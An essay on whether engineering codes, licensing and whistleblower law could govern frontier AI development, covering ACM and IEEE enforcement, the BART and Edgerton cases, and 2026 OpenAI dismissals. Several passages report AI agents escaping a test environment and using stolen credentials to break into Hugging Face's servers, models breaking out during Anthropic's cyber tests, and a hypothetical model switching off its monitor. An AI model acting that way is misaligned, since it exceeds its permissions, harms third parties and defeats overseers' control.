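After a 2018 gas explosion in Lawrence, Massachusetts, killed one person and injured 21, the state ended its licensing exemption for engineers who work for gas companies. Federal investigators recommended that all states do the same for public utilities, but in 2023, 32 states still exempted employees of private utilities. If AI followed this pattern, a disaster would lead one state to license the people who did that particular kind of work, and most other states would not change their rules.

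### The software exam and the Canadian alternative

An exemption matters only if the work counts as engineering, and state boards have seldom treated software that way. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. A national exam, which NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board wrote, followed in 2013. It attracted 81 candidates in its first five sittings, and NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, withdrew it after April 2019.

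Few people took the exam, even by the standards of small engineering fields. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam. Tim Miller, who ran the exams for NCEES, said it was hard to get people to take an exam if the boards weren't regulating the profession. A software engineer could do the same work for the same pay without it. The low turnout suggests that few people will seek a licence they don't need, but it is little evidence of how they would react to a mandatory one.

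Canadian provinces have stricter rules, because they restrict the title of engineer as well as the work. Ontario exempts in-house engineers only for work on machinery that their employer uses to make its own products. But in 2023, after a dispute between its engineering regulator and technology companies, Alberta changed its law to let people call themselves software engineers without a licence.

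Protecting the title would do little about AI. Many people who train models are called "researcher" or "member of technical staff", so a company would have to change few job titles to avoid the rule. A rule would make a difference only if it covered the work itself.

### How many AI developers are covered now?

Nobody appears to have counted how many AI developers hold an engineering licence or belong to ACM or IEEE. The nearest official figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. Of the 6.7 million Americans employed in computer and mathematical jobs, 6.4% held a government licence, compared with 19.1% in architecture and engineering and 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians. The computing figure probably overstates how many people an engineering board could discipline, because it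 includes licences of every kind.

Membership is also low. ACM had more than 100,000 members worldwide, according to *Approaching Ethical Guidelines for Data Scientists* (2019). Even if 100,000 of them had worked in American computing jobs, they would have made up only about 1.5% of that workforce. IEEE is larger, but many of its members work in other fields, such as power grids and radio. People who train frontier models may well join more often than the average programmer, since many of them have published at academic conferences. But membership is voluntary, so an engineer who dislikes a new clause can leave.

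Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* lists a project, begun in June 2023, to explore applying ACM's code to non-members. ACM could bar non-members from its conferences or journals, but it could not expel them.

### What happens to a complaint at ACM

Under ACM's 2022 procedure, a complaint about a member went to the chair of the society's ethics committee. It had to describe the facts and was supposed to identify the provisions at issue. It normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair could decline to pursue a complaint or start a case without one.

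If the chair went ahead, ACM staff or committee members interviewed the people involved, read the documents and could consult experts who were ACM members. They aimed to finish within six months. The chair then decided, in consultation with ACM's chief executive, whether the member had violated the code. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment or counselling, to bans on publishing or attending conferences, to suspension and expulsion.

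A member who disagreed could get a hearing before the ACM Council, the society's governing body, or before three of its members chosen at random. The Council had to find that the violation had more likely than not occurred. Any finding or penalty needed the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or two votes on a panel of three.

ACM updated the procedure in March 2024. Appeals used to go to the president but now go to a separate committee, whose decision is final. ACM says the committee must receive appeals within 30 days.

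Several of these rules would make an AI case harder to pursue. Suppose an engineer approved a model in January without having anyone assess the warning signs, and the model helped someone attack a water system in December. The 180-day deadline would have passed in July, so the case could proceed only if the chair chose to accept it late. ACM could also decline or postpone a complaint that was already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. That rule is sensible for a society with a small budget, but almost any AI disaster would lead to both a lawsuit and an investigation.

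An engineer who waited for the courts to finish might face ACM's panel years later, when expulsion would add little to whatever the courts had done. ACM could be more useful in cases where nobody had died and no law had been broken, such as when a colleague noticed a skipped assessment. But then the complainant would need documents that the company probably regards as secret.

### How often ACM uses its powers

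Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, published typical annual figures in 2023 for the three kinds of complaint that ACM handles:

| Type of complaint | Received each year | Suitable for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism and other publication offences | About 100 | About 35 |
| Harassment | 10–15 | 5–10 |
| Violations of the code of ethics | 5–10 | 2–5 |

ACM investigates at most about one code complaint a year for every 20,000 members. Enforcement at ASCE is similarly rare, with roughly one sanction a year for every 29,000 members. ACM's figures do not show how many investigations end in a penalty.

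ACM enforces its rules most actively to protect its own journals and conferences. That is understandable, because it holds the evidence when somebody copies a paper but does not hold a company's test logs. The volunteer committee that would have to judge those logs had 21 members in June 2024, four of whom worked in industry as far as Wolf knew. It was already busy that year, with "dozens of meetings" on complaints.

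Past cases also give engineers little guidance, because ACM keeps its proceedings largely confidential. In 2023 a committee proposed disclosing more about serious violations. A law firm advised ACM that the risk of a defamation claim would be "significant", although the draft did not require ACM to name anyone publicly. Engineers with a duty about AI would need decided cases to learn what "reasonable steps" means for someone testing a frontier model, and a society that fears lawsuits will be slow to publish them. NSPE avoids the problem by publishing opinions about anonymous cases, without punishing anyone.

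### What IEEE can do

According to IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021), anyone with "personal knowledge" of the facts may file a complaint about a member, a member of staff, or an outsider taking part in IEEE activities. This requirement would probably exclude somebody who had only read about a reckless release in the news. Rivera's colleagues could complain, but they might break their contracts if they attached the test results.

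IEEE explains that its conduct review committee gathers information and prepares findings, and that the outcome can be as mild as further education. For serious cases, IEEE's bylaws (IEEE, 2022) provide for a hearing board and final action by the board of directors. The bylaws list censure, suspension, loss of a membership grade and expulsion as penalties. IEEE does not appear to publish how often it imposes any of them.

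### Do codes change what engineers do?

Enforcement might matter less if engineers followed codes without it, but one experiment suggests that reading a code makes little difference to their decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports how 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short scenarios that raised ethical problems. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the ACM code when deciding what to do.

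The instruction had no observable effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes the researchers' conclusion that they "found no evidence that the ACM code of ethics influences ethical decision-making." Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), where the researchers worked, that the question was now what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

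The result suggests that printing a clause about AI catastrophe will not be enough, but the experiment tested a code in its weakest form. Participants answered alone, about imaginary situations, with no pressure from a boss and no penalty for a bad answer. Luegenbiehl and Davis think that a code works because engineers can rely on one another to follow it, and an individual questionnaire cannot test that. Some participants may already have agreed with the code, so reading it would not have changed their answers. With 168 people, the study could also have missed a small effect.

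Later writers on AI ethics have mostly cited this experiment rather than repeated it. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports similar findings from a broader meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour. The mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct, and codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

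That finding makes the ACM figures more worrying, because a society that investigates five cases a year is hardly enforcing its code actively. It also suggests that an employer could do more than a society to make a code effective, since a company sees its engineers' work every day and can require a competent assessment before every release.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI that closely resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt doubted that they would work as well as the medical principles, because AI development lacked four things that medicine had.

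Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have fiduciary duties to promote the patient's interests. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their companies' main duties are to shareholders. This contrast seems the least persuasive part of the argument when the subject is catastrophe. Civil engineers often have no patient either, but they accept a duty to protect a public they will never meet. And no one at an AI company wants a disaster that could kill them too. But the interests of the company and the public can still diverge over how much risk to take, because the company keeps the profits if nothing goes wrong and everyone shares the losses if something does.

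Medicine also has a long history of correcting itself after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and American research rules in the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI development had been through nothing comparable. This is a serious weakness for a duty about unprecedented harm, since the profession cannot wait until after an AI catastrophe to learn what the duty should have been. It would have to learn from smaller incidents, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

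Hospitals use ethics committees, review boards and earlier cases to turn a principle like avoiding harm into advice about a particular patient. AI developers had no proven equivalent in 2019. They now have more methods for doing this, including the risk frameworks that California requires of large developers. But outsiders still cannot confirm that the methods work, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report show.

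Mittelstadt's last point, about accountability, has held up best. A negligent doctor may be sued and lose the right to practise. Mittelstadt wrote that ACM and IEEE had no formal powers beyond expulsion, which has no consequences for a developer at work. This slightly understates ACM's powers, which include publishing bans. Such a ban could badly damage an academic's career, but it would hardly affect an employee whose company keeps its best research secret.

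Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with systems such as police facial recognition. He found it odd that society licenses people who provide a public service but not the people who build machines to replace them.

### A compulsory licence

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) developed a version of this idea in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*. Developers had asked them at conferences whether they should risk their jobs by objecting to unethical work. Employers could replace these developers, just as they could replace the lone engineer in Luegenbiehl and Davis's thought experiment.

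The proposed remedy is to require a licence for anyone who develops AI systems of medium or high risk. A national organisation, like a medical society, would keep a register of developers and write their professional code. A developer who behaved unethically could lose the licence, and with it the right to develop such systems.

This is Luegenbiehl and Davis's convention with a legal penalty, since the same code would bind anyone who could legally replace an engineer who refused. It would also have changed the calculation in the earlier example, where refusing reduced the risk only if enough colleagues were likely to refuse too. The three authors think it would also solve a problem for careful companies, which worry about losing business to careless ones. A careless company could not build its product if no developers were willing to help.

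Defining who needs the licence would be difficult. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that AI teams include people from many disciplines, some of whom already belong to another profession. A frontier model might involve statisticians, chip designers, security specialists, and contractors who grade its answers. Licensing all of them would require an enormous bureaucracy, but if only people called AI developers needed a licence, companies would change their job titles. A narrower rule could license only those who approve a training run or a release, much as a licensed engineer can take responsibility for a bridge that dozens of other people helped design.

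In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma combines licensing with malpractice liability. Liability would add enforcers besides a professional body. Injured people could sue, and an insurer might refuse to cover an engineer whose company skipped safety tests. The company would then have to run the tests or find an engineer willing to work uninsured.

Liability works better for repeated harms of moderate size than for a catastrophe. If a medical AI system keeps missing tumours, lawyers can show what a competent developer would have done, and insurance can compensate the patients. If an AI system caused a million deaths, an engineer could not pay the damages, and the standard of care would be hard to establish because so few companies train frontier models.

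### Would licensing survive a global labour market?

Medical licensing works partly because patients are usually in the same place as their doctors, so a government can stop an unlicensed surgeon from operating in its hospitals. But an AI model can be trained in one country and used in a hundred, which means a company can avoid a national licensing rule for developers by hiring abroad.

Differences between countries' licensing rules are a serious problem for the proposal by Strümke and colleagues, which depends on replacement developers being scarce. If one country bars its licensed developers from working on a model until someone has assessed a warning sign, and a neighbouring country has no such rule, a company with offices in both can move the work across the border. Strümke and colleagues recognise that rival organisations might publish conflicting codes, and they note that medicine's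 codes rest on declarations of the World Medical Association, which do not depend on any one country's laws. AI developers would need something similar. The World Federation of Engineering Organizations already issues a model code, but it cannot make anyone license AI developers.

Sharma's malpractice liability faces the same difficulty. A patient harmed in Ohio would struggle to collect damages from an engineer in another country, and a company could move its riskiest work to a place where engineers are hard to sue.

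However, the market for frontier developers is less global than the market for programmers. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they need very large data centres, which are harder to move than people. If the few countries that host these data centres agreed to require a licence, most frontier developers would need one. Getting rival governments to agree would be hard, but not every engineering board in the world would have to agree too.

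A government acting alone could also attach the requirement to the model, by forbidding anyone to sell a frontier model in its territory unless a locally licensed engineer had approved it. Similarly, a foreign firm that designs a bridge may need a local engineer to seal the plans. The developers' nationality would then matter much less. But the rule would not cover a model that a foreign company used only internally, or one whose weights were free to download. Anthropic judges several kinds of misalignment to be more dangerous in its own use than in outside use, which suggests that the first gap could be large.

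### When nobody builds the whole system

Licences and codes both assume that a panel can find the person who did something wrong. Mittelstadt argued that this is often impossible in AI. Large teams in several countries build a system together, no single person understands all of it, and people can rarely trace a fault to one member or one decision.

The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show why it can be hard to hold an individual responsible. The configuration error that left the models online was only one cause. The outcome also depended on how people trained the models, wrote their instructions, chose the pre-release tests and designed the monitoring. A panel could perhaps discipline the person who left the network connected, but that would punish the smallest mistake and leave the larger ones unpunished, because no individual clearly made them.

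AI now does much of the work as well. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, an Infobae article from that October. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code rather than write it line by line. ICE's guidance already bars members from delegating accountability to AI, and NSPE's Board of Ethical Review expects at least as much scrutiny of AI-generated work as of human work. A reviewer can meet that standard for one drainage plan, but it is much harder to meet when AI writes most of a company's code. A panel would have to decide how closely a competent engineer would have read that code.

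A deeper problem for the convention that Luegenbiehl and Davis describe is that a company might now give an AI model some of the work that engineers refuse. Luegenbiehl and Davis assumed that an employer who lost one engineer would have to hire another, who would refuse for the same reasons. An AI model cannot be expelled from a professional society or licensed by a board. It may refuse some tasks too, but its developer decides which ones it is trained to refuse. Engineers still have to approve the largest decisions, so a duty that applies to those approvals would lose less of its force than a general duty not to take part.

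### Putting the duty on the firm

If no individual controls the system, it makes sense to put some duties on the organisation that does. Mittelstadt recommended shifting from professional ethics to the ethics of organisations, because focusing on unethical individuals draws attention away from business models. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) makes a related argument about ordinary software, that whether a company should build a particular tool at all is a question of business ethics and should not be left to the developer or the development team.

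The British surveyors' body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), has rules for both individual members and firms. Its standard on the responsible use of AI took effect on 9 March 2026. Members who use AI must understand its limitations, how it fails and the risk that it will produce false or biased results. RICS-regulated firms that use AI to deliver surveying services must also write policies for its responsible use, based on a register of risks (Ward, 2026, *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*).

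Much of the standard is about keeping written records. Before using an AI system, surveyors must carry out and record a series of governance checks. When a system's output could materially affect a service, the member or firm must record that conclusion and the reasons for it. Someone investigating a complaint can therefore ask for these records without first working out which employee should have spoken up.

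The standard covers surveyors who use AI and does not address training powerful models. It also leaves the member or firm to decide whether an output is material, so a firm that wants to avoid paperwork will be tempted to say it isn't. But the same approach could work for a developer. The company would have to keep a register of warning signs, such as the four tests in which Rivera's model switched off its monitor, and record who assessed each one before release. The duty would stay with the company even if Rivera left, half the team were in another country, or an AI model had written the code.

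ACM and IEEE could not easily enforce such a rule, because their codes apply to individuals and, unlike RICS, they do not regulate companies. They could write a model policy and ask companies to adopt it, but they would have no power over those that ignored it. Governments are better placed to enforce such duties. California's law already places duties about catastrophic risk on large developers and allows fines for violations. Placing these duties on companies also holds industry to the argument it made in 1940, when companies won their exemptions by promising to take responsibility for their engineers' work.

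One weakness of a duty on the firm is that a fine falls on shareholders, while the person who ignored the warning may keep a bonus. NSPE has proposed keeping somebody personally responsible. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it called for a licensed engineer or certified person to oversee the protection of the public in AI development, with authority to approve or reject a project's methods and other features.

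An engineer who signs off on a bridge can check the calculations and vouch for the result. Nobody can vouch for a frontier model in the same way, so an engineer asked to certify that one was safe would have to sign dishonestly or refuse. The engineer could make the narrower claim that the company had recorded the warning signs and that a competent person had assessed them. The company would be responsible to the public for having the assessment done, and one named engineer would be responsible for telling the public truthfully whether it was.

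## Would a code protect an engineer who refuses or reports?

If a code requires engineers to tell the public whether a company assessed its warning signs, an engineer may one day have to report that it didn't. The company can fire the engineer for that, and the code can't reverse the firing. Engineers have been trying to turn the duty to report into some kind of protection since 1972, when San Francisco's new rail system fired three of them.

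### The BART engineers

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) planned to run trains at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control, using equipment from Westinghouse. Three members of its staff came to distrust the work, as Stephen Unger recounts in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. Unger, a computer scientist who later chaired IEEE's ethics committee, was firmly on their side.

Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, sent his superiors five memos, the first in April 1969. In one report he predicted the control system would fail every three and a half hours on average, stopping a train each time. Blankenzee, a programmer, sent similar memos and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, who monitored the contractors, thought nobody was supervising the installation and testing properly.

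Late in 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix gave the other directors a report and then told the press about the controversy. In February 1972 the board backed the managers, by ten votes to two in most accounts. The managers worked out who had talked to Helix and told the three to resign or be fired. They refused to resign, and BART fired them in early March without written reasons. By Hjortsvang's account, which Friedlander reported, the general manager accused them of disloyalty.

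On 2 October 1972, three weeks after the first passengers boarded, a faulty component sent a train the wrong speed command. The train overran the station at Fremont and ran into a sandpile, according to IEEE Spectrum. Several passengers were hurt, but nobody died. The three engineers had complained mostly about how BART managed and tested the system, so the crash supported their general worry rather than a specific prediction. Several independent studies, including one by a panel of engineers for the state senate, gave them stronger support by broadly confirming their concerns.

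Bruder, a licensed engineer, had called the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers for help just before the board's vote. A local chapter investigated and agreed with the three, and the society sent the state senate a critical report.

According to Unger's encyclopedia entry *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, some of the society's officers then charged the chapter with unethical conduct under a rule in their code against criticising other engineers. One of them was the president who had taken Bruder's call. The society's board dismissed the charge and commended the chapter, but the society withdrew from the affair at about the same time, apparently under pressure from members who worked for BART's engineering consultants. Roy Anderson, who had helped to lead the chapter's inquiry, asked in *Ethical professionals without support* (1974) whether engineering societies could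 protect engineers like these and concluded that "the answer probably is no".

### What IEEE asked the court to decide

The three engineers sued BART for $885,000. On 9 January 1975, IEEE filed a brief supporting them that addressed principles and left the facts of the case to the parties. It asked the court to rule that every engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten promise to protect public safety. An employer who fired an engineer for keeping that promise would then be breaking the contract.

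Most American employees work "at will", meaning that the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. IEEE's argument was a clever way around this. If the court had accepted it, an engineer could have used a professional duty to win damages from an employer who had never agreed to any code. IEEE relied on a general duty to the public rather than the text of its own code, which was probably wise because the modernised code dated only from 1974.

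The court never ruled on the argument. Shortly after IEEE filed the brief, the engineers accepted a settlement of a reported $75,000, about 8% of what they had claimed. They were short of money and unsure of winning. They had also weakened their case by falsely telling BART's managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention. They would have lost their jobs if they had told the truth, but honesty is a professional duty too, so an engineer who relies on a professional duty in court has to expect questions about their own honesty.

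Unger notes that a 1980 case took the principle further. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company in New Jersey, refused to keep working on a medicine for infants and others because it contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The state's supreme court accepted that firing an employee could be unlawful if it violated a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code could sometimes express such a mandate. But it ruled against Pierce because it regarded the dispute over saccharin as a difference of medical opinion, and because the company could not test the drug on people without the regulator's permission.

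The Pierce decision is binding in only one state, but its reasoning poses a problem for a duty about AI catastrophe. An engineer who refuses to work on a model because it might escape control is in much the same position as Pierce, since qualified colleagues disagree about the danger. The narrower duty not to approve a release that has not been assessed would give such an engineer a stronger case.

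Later engineers also faced the at-will rule in court. *Judges Versus Engineers* describes a suit by an engineer named Monts, who said his employer had fired him for protesting about shoddy practices and building code violations. He argued that engineers have an ethical obligation to speak out. Because he was an at-will employee with no written contract, he faced a heavy burden in proving his case.

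### How IEEE came to support whistleblowers, and why it stopped

In 1978, IEEE set up a procedure for members whose careers had suffered because they followed its code. The first to benefit was Virginia Edgerton, a systems analyst working for a committee of New York City officials. According to Unger's *Virginia Edgerton*, she learned in 1977 that the committee planned to put a new information system for prosecutors on the computer that already dispatched police cars. She feared that the extra load would slow the response to emergency calls, and she found no sign that anyone had checked.

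Virginia Edgerton's supervisor told her to drop the matter. She asked IEEE for advice and wrote a memo calling for a study. When he rejected the memo, she sent it to the committee's members, and he fired her for violating his orders. Two IEEE committees investigated and found that the society's code fully justified what she had done. In April 1979 she received an award for service in the public interest, with a certificate and $750 (Lindsey, 1979, *CSIT honors Virginia Edgerton*). The three BART engineers had shared the first such award a year earlier.

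Edgerton claimed only that somebody qualified should find out whether the dispatch system would slow down, so IEEE could support her without first settling the technical question. An engineer who asks for an investigation of a model's odd behaviour could make the same argument. The city never put the extra load on the police computer, though nobody has established why.

After Edgerton's case, the procedure was almost unused for 18 years. Unger, in a later essay on IEEE's ethics work, attributes this to a near-total lack of publicity. IEEE tried again in the 1990s with an ethics committee, which opened a hotline in August 1996 to give engineers informal advice.

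One or two people got in touch each week. One engineer had found a misplaced valve in his company's infant respirator, which could expose infants to dangerously high lung pressure. Another worked on software for monitoring patients in intensive care, and his group planned to get back on schedule by testing less. The volunteers sometimes told callers that their case would be hard to make and that they would do better to look for another job. IEEE later approved formal support in two cases, the first time it had done so since Edgerton's case.

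IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline in August 1997, after it had run for a year. Its lawyers and insurance committee had warned that somebody might sue. Unger, who had answered many of the calls, thought the danger was tiny. The professional body for American accountants took more than 7,000 calls a year on its ethics line without being sued as a result. The American Association of University Professors, which had advised academics on disputes with their employers for decades, hadn't faced a lawsuit either. The professors' association is the better comparison, because an accountant who asks about a rule may not be in a dispute with anyone.

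The executive committee appointed a task force, which recommended reopening the hotline and found that $1 million of liability insurance would cost about $5,000 a year. The committee rejected the recommendation in February 1998. The treasurer said the available policies were unsatisfactory but did not explain why.

The ethics committee also wanted a fund, paid for by donations, to support engineers who had got into trouble for following the code. IEEE's lawyer worried that the tax authorities might regard this as using a charity's money for private benefit, and suggested asking them for a ruling in advance. Others objected that asking might lead the authorities to look into IEEE's other activities, and the proposal went no further.

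Unger's account gives one side of the dispute, and the executive committee may have had better reasons than the ones he heard, because IEEE's president sent him out of the room while the lawyer explained the risks. But judging by the reasons Unger reports, IEEE gave up a useful service to avoid an unlikely but expensive lawsuit, which is more caution than most of its members' employers probably showed about unlikely accidents.

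According to ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, an outside help line that a member proposed in 1999 largely took over the hotline's work. IEEE's society on the social implications of technology still gave an award in 2001 to Salvador Castro, another engineer who had lost his job. But IEEE's board later restricted ethical support. A critic of that policy points out in ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics* that in IEEE's three major cases (BART, Edgerton and Castro), IEEE stepped in only after the employer had fired the engineer.

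IEEE still has a reporting line, but limits it to conduct with a clear connection to IEEE's own policies, operations or interests, and offers no legal advice, according to its *WHAT TO KNOW BEFORE SUBMITTING A REPORT*. An engineer worried about an employer's AI model would probably have to look elsewhere for help.

### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company asked METR to investigate independently. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

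Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives both sides. Korbak, the technical contact for METR, said OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

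Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to a news site and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

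OpenAI replied the next day that it had parted ways with them after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

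Later in the month, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspicion that the researchers had leaked model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives called them "apparent whistleblowers" in a letter to OpenAI and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that the representatives also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers.

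Those are the right questions, but the public accounts don't contain the answers. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for privacy. OpenAI apparently gave Korbak and Wang different reasons, which could mean it found several violations or was looking for excuses. The company may also have legal reasons for saying little about former employees.

### How far the cases are alike

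BART's managers complained of disloyalty, Edgerton's supervisor of disobedience, and OpenAI of mishandled information. Each employer objected to how the employees had communicated rather than to their views on safety. That doesn't show that OpenAI's reason is a pretext, because a company would give the same reason if employees really had leaked its secrets.

The evidence in these cases differs a good deal. Outside investigators confirmed the BART engineers' technical complaints, and nobody disputes that the engineers went to a member of BART's own board. Edgerton also wrote to the people her supervisor worked for. At OpenAI, the main disagreement is about conduct, including whether the three shared anything they should not have. Proof that the company's models are dangerous or safe would not settle that disagreement.

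Whether a code would support the three therefore depends on the facts. If OpenAI fired Korbak for giving METR information that the company had asked him to provide, almost any engineering code would support him. If the three passed model designs to a friend at another organisation, few codes would excuse them, unless the disclosure was necessary to protect the public.

IEEE dealt with this kind of disagreement in Edgerton's case by appointing a committee and inviting the employer to respond. A professional society could offer to do the same for AI researchers, but it would need to see messages and documents that the company considers secret, and it would have no power to demand them.

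### Confidentiality inside the codes

A code usually gives engineers both a duty to keep secrets and a duty to report dangers. In the ASCE and NSPE codes, protecting the public can override confidentiality. But in the BCS code, the duty to be open about a product's performance gives way to a legal obligation of confidentiality, so an employer could limit that duty by writing a broad enough contract.

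ICE tells members to avoid entering any contract that would undermine their responsibility to comply with its code. A member offered a job at an AI company should therefore object to a clause that forbids reporting dangers to a regulator. A famous researcher might get the clause removed, but a new graduate probably wouldn't.

This problem exists in AI. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they offered few details about the dangers. The lack of detail does weaken the letter as evidence, but it is also what we would expect if confidentiality agreements kept the signatories from speaking.

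Unusually, ICE's Rule 6 also requires members to promptly notify their employer or the relevant authority of a genuine concern if whistleblowing law protects them. This condition is humane, because it doesn't require anyone to give up a career. But it also means that members in countries with no such law, who are the most exposed, have no duty under this provision. ICE's guidance still forbids them to wilfully ignore or conceal wrongdoing.

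The other provision requires members to support a colleague who raises such a concern in good faith. If Rivera's manager were an ICE member and punished Rivera for an honest report, Rivera could complain to ICE about the manager. The provision would not bind a manager who had never joined ICE. The duty to support colleagues is probably the most useful provision in any of these codes for someone who speaks up, because it doesn't leave the whole duty with that person. Luegenbiehl and Davis's convention needs a similar duty, because engineers can't rely on one another if each faces the employer alone.

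### What the law adds

California's SB 53 gives some AI employees protection that a professional society cannot provide. A frontier developer may not retaliate against an employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but not proof. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

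In court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule suits disputes in which the employer cites a policy on sensitive information and the employee suspects another motive.

California's AI whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who trains models and happens to notice something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

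SB 53 also protects disclosures only to listed recipients, who do not include journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak and Balesni might count as covered employees because they investigated a serious incident. But conversations with METR or Greenblatt would not obviously be protected disclosures, even if the researchers' account of them is entirely true.

Another difficulty is that the definition of catastrophic risk requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". An employee who fears something without precedent may have to persuade a court that the fear was reasonable. Pierce lost because of a similar problem. Reporting a violation, such as a breach of the company's own published framework, is safer.

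A 2019 European Union directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to set up a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also report directly to a public authority, and they can go public if nobody acts on their report or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026, the directive's protections have also covered people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

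The European rules cover more employees than SB 53 because protection does not depend on the employee's job. But they protect only reports of lawbreaking, and a lawful release can still be dangerous. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an engineer could report a missing assessment as a breach.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. It would therefore protect engineers who report dangers from lawful releases better than the European rules do.

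### Leaving, or signing together

Some employees leave instead. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could become too powerful for people to control. He was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council's speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the city considered a package of safety bills. Resigning removes the risk of being fired, but the company can still enforce a confidentiality agreement, and the former employee no longer sees what it is doing.

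Employees of AI companies have also acted together outside any professional body. In July 2026, more than 1,100 signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The June 2024 letter had 13 signatories. A company that can replace one dissenter would struggle to replace several hundred experienced researchers.

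The 2026 letter has some features of Luegenbiehl and Davis's convention. Each signer could see that many others shared the concern, including people at rival companies. The letter didn't require a vote by a society's board, a definition of catastrophe or an agreed probability. Signers also didn't have to reveal any secrets, so signing was much safer than reporting a particular test result.

The people who signed the letter to the government did not promise to do anything at work, and no panel can discipline a signatory who approves a reckless release the next day. The letter also gives no legal protection of its own. American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but a request about national AI policy might not qualify. The signatures make it more likely that an engineer who refuses dangerous work has sympathetic colleagues, but those colleagues might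 still do the work themselves.

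## Does competition law limit what a profession may forbid?

The AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter made no promises to one another. If they had agreed to refuse certain work, they might have faced problems under competition law. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade. In a case about an engineering code of ethics, the Supreme Court established that this applies even if the competitors sincerely believe the restriction protects the public.

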